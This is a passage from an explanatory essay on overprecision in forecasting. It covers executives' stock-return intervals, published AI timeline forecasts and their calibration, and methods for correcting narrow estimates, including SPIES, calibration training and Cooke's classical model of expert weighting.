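This hit rate calls for some caution because everyone who answers in the same quarter faces the same outcome. The 13,300 forecasts are therefore tested against only 40 overlapping yearly returns, which include the 2008 crash. None of the 280 executives surveyed in the first quarter of 2008 gave an interval that contained the next year's return. But the hit rate was only 59% even in the calmest quarters, and the intervals were also narrow compared with past returns. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of historical one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval wider than that.

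A low hit rate can also come from intervals that are wide enough but centred in the wrong place. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and found that this was not the main problem. The average forecast and the average actual return were both about 5%. Actual returns had a standard deviation of 17.1 points, and the average interval was 14.3 points wide. If returns are roughly normal, an interval that wide would contain the outcome about 32% of the time even when centred on the true average. The executives' hit rate over the whole period was 31.5%, so the narrowness of their intervals is enough to explain it.

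The executives also seemed too sure about their own companies. In one survey, their 80% intervals for the return on their firm's new investments implied a standard deviation of only 5.3%, while firms' actual returns on invested capital had varied by 36.5%. The comparison is rough, since executives know things about their own projects that outsiders don't. But those who gave narrow intervals for the stock market also tended to give narrow ones for their own projects, which suggests that overprecision carries over into their work.

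The link to company decisions is weaker. Executives who were one standard deviation more overprecise about ten-year returns worked at firms that invested 0.6 percentage points more of their assets each year, compared with an average of 8.7%. Those who were more overprecise about one-year returns worked at firms with debt about 1.3 points higher as a share of assets, compared with an average of 22.5%. One-year overprecision had no statistically significant relation to investment, nor did ten-year overprecision to debt.

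Causation could run either way, since aggressive firms may hire confident people. Ben-David and colleagues therefore examined what changed when firms got a new finance chief. Investment rose more under new chiefs who were overprecise about ten-year returns, but the result was only marginally significant, and debt showed no clear change. They don't conclude that overprecision caused the higher investment.

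Boutros and colleagues followed executives who answered the survey repeatedly and found that they adjusted only slightly after a miss. The next interval was about 15% wider on average, which added only 2 points to intervals averaging 12.3. Even if every miss added 2 points, it would take about 14 misses to reach the historical range of roughly 40 points. But the response faded, from 3 points after a first miss to nothing by the ninth. The executives who were most overprecise at the start widened their intervals by only 3%, compared with 24% for the least overprecise.

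Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which people update their beliefs rationally but start out holding them too strongly. Suppose an executive believes that returns have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and is as sure of this as if she had watched 40 years of such returns. The market return then misses her forecast by 17 points. Averaging this one squared error with 40 squared errors of 5.5 raises her standard deviation to about 6, so her interval grows by 10%. If her belief were only as strong as 10 years of data would justify, the same miss would widen her interval by a third. Each further year also adds to the weight of her past experience, so she responds less to the next surprise. The model explains why learning is slow, but not why executives are so certain at the start when decades of market returns are freely available.

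### What would show overprecision in AI forecasts

Forecasts of technology and the economy can be worse calibrated than physical measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe nearly 400 projections of American energy demand in 1990, made between 1983 and 1987. The errors fit a distribution in which almost half of outcomes fall more than two standard deviations from the forecast, compared with about a quarter for physical measurements. (The Department of Energy hadn't said how likely its ranges were to contain the outcome, so the analysis assumed 68%.) The later projections were generally more accurate, but their ranges were narrower, so they were no better calibrated.

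A similar analysis of AI forecasts would need many intervals whose outcomes are known, since one wrong date shows very little. The intervals should also cover questions that don't all depend on the same thing. Someone who underestimates the general pace of AI progress could miss on ten benchmarks at once, which would be closer to one mistake than to ten. If nearly all the misses are on the same side, the intervals may be centred on the wrong values. Misses on both sides are clearer evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

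Comparing people's intervals can sometimes reveal a problem before the outcome is known. Suppose one person is 90% sure that an event will happen between 2027 and 2029, and another is 90% sure it will happen between 2035 and 2045. The intervals don't overlap, so at least one must miss. In a larger group, if no possible answer lies inside more than half of the intervals, at least half must miss.

The survey in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) allows both tests. Carlini asked readers of his website about 30 questions on the future of AI. Half were yes-or-no questions, and the other half asked for a low and a high value that the reader was 90% sure the answer would fall between. He planned to email readers once a year until January 2030 to show them how their predictions had held up, so a complete hit rate will take years to collect. But anyone with the readers' answers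 could apply the compatibility test right away.

Even if half of the intervals on one question were bound to miss, the group could still be well calibrated. A well calibrated group misses 10% of the time across all questions, so it can miss much more often on one if it misses less often on others. With 15 interval questions, a 50% miss rate on one of them would account for a third of the misses expected from such a group. Several such questions would be hard to reconcile with good calibration. Some readers may also interpret a question differently from others, which would make their intervals look more incompatible than their beliefs are. The test also applies only to the group, so it can't identify which readers are too sure.

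### Published AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability or impact. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than side with either camp in the public debate. That debate often treats the main forecasters as confident rivals, with one camp expecting the change within a few years and the other decades from now.

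Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone who holds a narrow range must think it very unlikely that an equally capable peer sees the matter more clearly. His second is that many of the experts themselves have broad distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure in the short-timelines camp, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's forecast is for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, and to double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

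These intervals pass the compatibility test because any date from about 2029 to 2050 falls inside both, though the two men are forecasting somewhat different things. Ord also compares the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped considerably. In a collection of leading estimates from the same year, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide, so the charge of overprecision fits these forecasts poorly.

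The charge of overprecision is more plausible against some public statements. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gives only about a 50% chance that a comparable level of AI will arrive by the end of 2030. They can't both be well calibrated on this question unless they mean different things by it or have different information. But the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong, and Amodei's confidence could turn out to be justified.

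A range can also be too wide. Someone who gives an 80% interval of a century for an event that the evidence places within a decade is underprecise. Very wide intervals rarely miss, but they carry little information. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to doubt a narrow forecast, but it doesn't determine how wide the forecast should be. Agreement doesn't justify a narrow forecast either, because forecasters read the same evidence and one another's work, and the speed-of-light measurements show how misleading agreement can be under those conditions.

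Large revisions can also be a sign of overprecision. As Hammitt and Shlyakhter explain, people with coherent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move their average estimate in a particular direction, and their current uncertainty limits how large they can expect their revisions to be. Someone whose revisions are repeatedly large compared with their stated uncertainty was probably too sure. Ord cites figures from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the average forecast of the time until human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. This drop would show overprecision only if the early forecasts had given very little probability to such short timelines, since a wide distribution centred on a late date could have allowed for them.

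### Models, forecasts and single years

Some timelines come from computer models, whose ranges include only the uncertainty that modelers put into them. Suppose a modeler assumes that the length of the tasks AI can complete must double ten more times, and that each doubling takes between 5 and 7 months. The model then gives a range of 4.2 to 5.8 years. But that range also depends on the assumption that the pace stays constant. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the total falls to 3.3 years. If each takes 10% more time, it rises to 8 years.

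Running the original model thousands of times would never produce either of these results, however carefully the authors chose the range for the doubling time. The authors may know this and give a wider range in their overall forecast, which also allows for the model being wrong. A critic who finds that a model leaves out an important source of uncertainty has shown that its output is too narrow, but would have to look at the authors' overall forecast to show that they are overprecise. Physicists' published error bars may likewise leave out doubts that they hold privately.

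A forecast can also seem more precise than the forecaster intended when other people report it. *AI 2027* took its name from a year that had once been Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. According to Ord, 2027 had become more of an illustrative early date by the time Kokotajlo and his co-authors were writing, but many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. Ord thinks that even an accurate summary of Kokotajlo's current median, "4 years," would lead almost everyone to imagine something like three to five years.

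A single year is also a poor basis for planning. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance of this level of AI arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. If the current term ends in January 2029 without such AI, many people will probably say the forecast failed, although Kokotajlo gave that outcome a 72% chance.

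## Methods for correcting overprecise estimates

Someone who needs better intervals can change the question, train the people who answer it, or accept their answers and give more weight to experts with a good record.

### SPIES

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, introduced a method called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates) to make people consider values they would otherwise overlook. A person sees all the possible outcomes divided into bins and gives each bin a probability, making sure the total is 100%. A computer, rather than the person, then works out a 90% interval from these probabilities.

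Suppose someone forecasts the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month from now. She gives 6% to the 40s (in °F), 16% to the 50s, 40% to the 60s, 30% to the 70s and 8% to the 80s. The calculation of a 90% interval starts with the most probable bin, the 60s, and adds neighbouring bins until the total reaches 90%. Adding the 70s and the 50s brings the total to 86%. Half of the 80s bin supplies the remaining 4%, so the interval runs from 50 to 85 degrees. The same answers give a 70% interval, from 60 to 80, without another question.

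Haran and colleagues compared these intervals with 90% intervals that people stated directly.

| Quantity | Participants | Hit rate, stated intervals | Hit rate, SPIES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature in Pittsburgh | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which presidents first won election | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The temperature results depend on very few outcomes. All the Pittsburgh forecasts were for days with highs between 67°F and 73°F, so unusual weather could have changed everyone's hit rate at once. The questions about presidents are a better test because they covered 16 presidents spread over a century. The SPIES intervals on those questions were twice as wide as the stated ones (36 years against 18), but their hit rate was still 13 percentage points too low.

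The choice of bins also affects the answers. For the Washington forecasts, some participants saw ten main bins and others saw twenty narrower ones. Those with twenty spread their probability over more bins (6.4 on average, against 4.2), but not enough to make up for the narrower bins, so their intervals were narrower. The hit rates of the two groups did not differ significantly.

### Hu and Simmons's challenge

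Someone who thinks an outcome is impossible may still give its bin 1% or 2% because the form has a space for it. A few such entries widen the computed interval without changing what the person believes. Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, avoided this problem by measuring everyone's confidence the same way. They ran ten preregistered studies, meaning that they published their plans before collecting the data.

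In a typical study, people guessed a number, such as how many points a football team would score. Hu and Simmons randomly assigned them to build a belief distribution, to state a 90% interval or to do neither. Everyone then rated their confidence in the guess and estimated the probability that it was within a few points of the truth. In one study, people could also bet a 20-cent bonus on their guess.

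In seven of Hu and Simmons's ten studies, people who had built a belief distribution were significantly more confident on at least one measure, and no study found a significant decrease. Hu and Simmons had expected the exercise to reduce confidence. In one basketball study, people who only made a guess gave it a 57% chance of being within five points, while those who had also built a distribution gave it 62%. Only about a third of the guesses in either group were that close, so people were already overconfident and the exercise made it worse. The effect did not depend on the order of the tasks or on whether the true answer was extreme or moderate.

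The increase in confidence seems to come from assigning the probabilities. In two studies, some people only ticked the bins that might contain the answer, and their confidence did not change significantly. Others ticked bins and then assigned probabilities, and they became more confident. Most people put high probabilities close to their own guess, and Hu and Simmons suspect that doing so convinces them the guess was right.

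Confidence can rise while computed intervals get wider, because the two depend on different parts of the distribution. Suppose someone guesses that 65% of people prefer music to podcasts on a walk, and would state a 90% interval from 50% to 80%. On the SPIES form, she gives 58% to the bin from 60% to 70%, 14% to the bin on each side of it and 2% to each of the other seven. The middle three bins hold only 86%, so the calculation adds another bin on each side, and the small probabilities she gave the outer bins widen the interval to 40% to 90%. But she has also assigned 58% to the bin containing her own guess and only 2% to most of the others, which could easily make her more confident in that guess.

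A study of 1,816 people found both effects. According to the supplementary materials from Hu and Simmons, the intervals computed from people's distributions averaged 41 points wide, while the intervals people stated averaged 37. But the people who built distributions thought their guesses were 3.4 percentage points more likely to be close to the truth. There was also direct evidence that the form widens intervals artificially. When people first ticked the bins they considered possible, more than 60% then gave some probability to bins they had not ticked.

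Haran and colleagues also reported that the benefit of SPIES carried over to intervals people stated later. Participants who had answered eight questions with SPIES stated intervals for the remaining presidents that averaged 21 years wide, compared with 16 years for those who had started by stating intervals. Hu and Simmons objected that people may simply become less sure as a quiz goes on. They had half of 1,915 participants build a distribution before stating an interval for the same question, and these intervals were no wider than the other half's.

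SPIES can still be useful to someone who needs a range, since its intervals contained the truth more often. But part of the extra width may come from the form, so the results should be checked against known outcomes. Soll and colleagues note that many earlier studies also found overconfidence in full belief distributions. There is little reason to expect the exercise to make a forecaster less sure of her best guess. However, Hu and Simmons tested only online volunteers, and the increase in confidence tended to shrink over successive questions, so experts who use the method regularly might respond differently.

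### Calibration training

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and consists of six video modules with practice tests. In the tests, trainees give 90% intervals and answer true-or-false questions, stating their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. After each test, they see the correct answers and how their results compare with their stated confidence.

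To estimate an interval, trainees learn to start with an extremely wide range and then apply a betting test to each end. For the upper end, a trainee imagines two ways to win $1,000. She wins the first bet if the true value is below her upper bound, and the second if a wheel with a 95% chance of paying out stops in her favour. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 95% sure of her bound and should raise it. If she prefers to bet on her bound, she should lower it. She keeps adjusting the bound until she has no preference. Finally, in a step called a premortem, she assumes her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts it again.

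The analysts answered questions about city populations before the course and again afterwards, usually within a few days. Kelly and Mandel don't report the hit rates of the 90% intervals, but their statistics imply a rise from roughly 38% to 74%. The course used general knowledge questions on many topics, so the improvement carried over to a test on a single topic. The study had no untrained comparison group, but the questions before and after were matched for how familiar the cities were.

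On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and even more so afterwards. Those who improved most on intervals were no more likely than the others to improve on these questions. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence, rather than teaching analysts to recognise when they were likely to be right. Such training helps overconfident people but harms those who are already underconfident.

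Some earlier training studies used two-choice questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about intervals. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments, with feedback after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and three sessions produced the same pattern. Alpert and Raiffa's students, who estimated intervals, had also improved after a single round of feedback. The gains in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

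The gains from training may last. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), 15 former trainees answered 500 questions between three months and a year after their training, and were better calibrated than 12 untrained people. The untrained group claimed complete certainty for 22% of their answers and got 85% of those right, while the trainees claimed it for about 10% and got 96% of those right. But this test was about as hard as the ones the trainees had practised on. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the trainees may have done well only because the test's difficulty happened to suit them.

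Eight people who studied probability judgment, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, took the same test. All eight were underconfident, by an average of 7 percentage points. They knew that people are usually too sure of themselves and seem to have overcorrected.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016), a frequently cited study of forecasting training, found that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy scores by 6% to 11% in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The forecasters gave probabilities for events rather than intervals, and their scores were based on the squared difference between each probability and what happened. Those scores can improve because people get better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so the result doesn't show that training widens intervals.

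### Asking how one might be wrong

In *Perfectly Confident* (2020), Moore turns research on overconfidence into practical advice. His main suggestion is to ask how one might be wrong. He also recommends assigning probabilities to the full range of outcomes, imagining in advance that a plan has failed, listening to people who disagree, and recording how accurate one's forecasts turn out to be.

Haran and colleagues describe a study by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) in which people became less confident in their answers to two-choice questions after thinking of evidence against them. It is less clear whether this helps with intervals. In an experiment reported in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, people gave two estimates for each question, each with a 90% range. For both estimates, the ranges contained the truth only about 30% to 35% of the time in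 every group, including the one that used a strategy of considering the opposite.

Hu and Simmons tried several other ways of making people think about alternatives. Asking for a second and third best guess increased confidence in the first. Asking people how surprising they would find each range of outcomes had no significant effect on confidence. Ticking the possible ranges lowered confidence slightly in one study, but not in the next two.

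These failures don't rule out Moore's main suggestion, because listing other values doesn't give people a reason to believe any of them. In follow-up studies, Hu and Simmons asked people why their confidence had changed after building a distribution. Many of those who became less sure said they had noticed outcomes they hadn't considered. Most of those who became more sure said their prediction now seemed more likely or the alternatives seemed implausible. Asking how one might be wrong may therefore help only when people find a plausible answer, such as a reason to expect a trend to break.

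Other parts of the advice have less direct support. Feedback can improve calibration, which supports the advice to keep score, but people rarely learn the outcomes of everyday forecasts as quickly as they do in a training course. The analysts' course included a premortem and several other techniques, so its results don't show how much the premortem contributed.

### Cooke's classical model

Training that only teaches people to give wider ranges can raise hit rates but make the ranges less useful. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that scores experts on both calibration and informativeness. In his "classical model," experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the quantities of interest and for test questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Their scores on the test questions determine how much weight their estimates of the other quantities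 get.

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 5% of true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each middle bin and 5% in the highest. The calibration score measures how compatible the expert's results are with those shares:

Calibration = P(χ² > 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

Here N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in bin i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. χ² is a chi-squared random variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

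Suppose an expert answers ten test questions and the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the bins. The sum is 2 × (0.1 × ln 2 + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)), or about 0.044. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 0.89. The chance that χ² exceeds 0.89 is 0.83, which is her score. If the answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, the same calculation gives 15.0 and a score of about 0.002.

| True answers in each bin | Hits out of ten | Calibration score |
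| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 7 | 0.31 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 9 | 0.003 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 | 0.002 |

An expert whose 90% intervals contain all ten true answers scores lower than one whose intervals contain eight, because 90% intervals should sometimes miss. An expert whose intervals contain nine can score close to zero if every true answer lies above the expert's median estimate, a bias that the hit rate alone would not reveal.

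The informativeness score compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over a background range, which the analyst sets slightly wider than the experts' answers:

Information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), averaged over the questions

Here rᵢ is the share of the background range that bin i covers, measured on a logarithmic scale for quantities that span several orders of magnitude. If the range runs from 0 to 100, quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, while quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15.

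An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and it is zero if calibration falls below a chosen cutoff. If the expert with eight hits gives the wider ranges and the one with four hits gives the narrower ones, their products are about 0.19 and 0.002. Without a cutoff, the first expert then gets about 90 times the weight of the second. The calibration score varies far more than the information score, so an expert can't make up for severe overprecision by giving narrow ranges. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

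### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The obvious alternative to performance weights is to give every expert the same weight. Performance weights usually do better on the test questions, but this is weak evidence because the same questions determined the weights. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, left out one question at a time, computed the weights from the rest and tested the combined forecast on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least that well about 21% of the time.

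Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights. Leaving out a question on which an expert did badly raises her weight, and the test then uses that question to evaluate the weights.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) weighted experts by their performance on 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the remaining 20%, averaging over all such splits. Performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good. The advantage came from information, which was about twice as high as with equal weights, while calibration was worse, at about 75% of the equal-weight score.

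The choice therefore depends on what the forecast is for. Averaging everyone's distributions equally usually gives a wide range, because it includes all their disagreements, so someone who mainly wants to avoid overprecision may prefer it. Performance weights suit someone who will accept somewhat worse calibration for a much narrower range.

Another objection is that ten or so questions are too few to separate skill from luck. In the table above, one more miss lowers the calibration score from 0.83 to 0.31 and removes most of the expert's weight. To test this objection, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, randomly scrambled the assessments among the experts on each panel. If scores differed only by luck, the scrambled panels should have looked like the real ones. They did not, which is strong evidence that some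 experts are better than others, though any one expert's score can still be very inaccurate.

It is harder to show that skill on test questions carries over to the questions analysts need answered. Analysts draw test questions from the experts' own field to make this more likely, but they usually can't check the result, because they turn to experts when the true values are unavailable. Most of the evidence for performance weights therefore comes from using performance on some test questions to predict performance on others.
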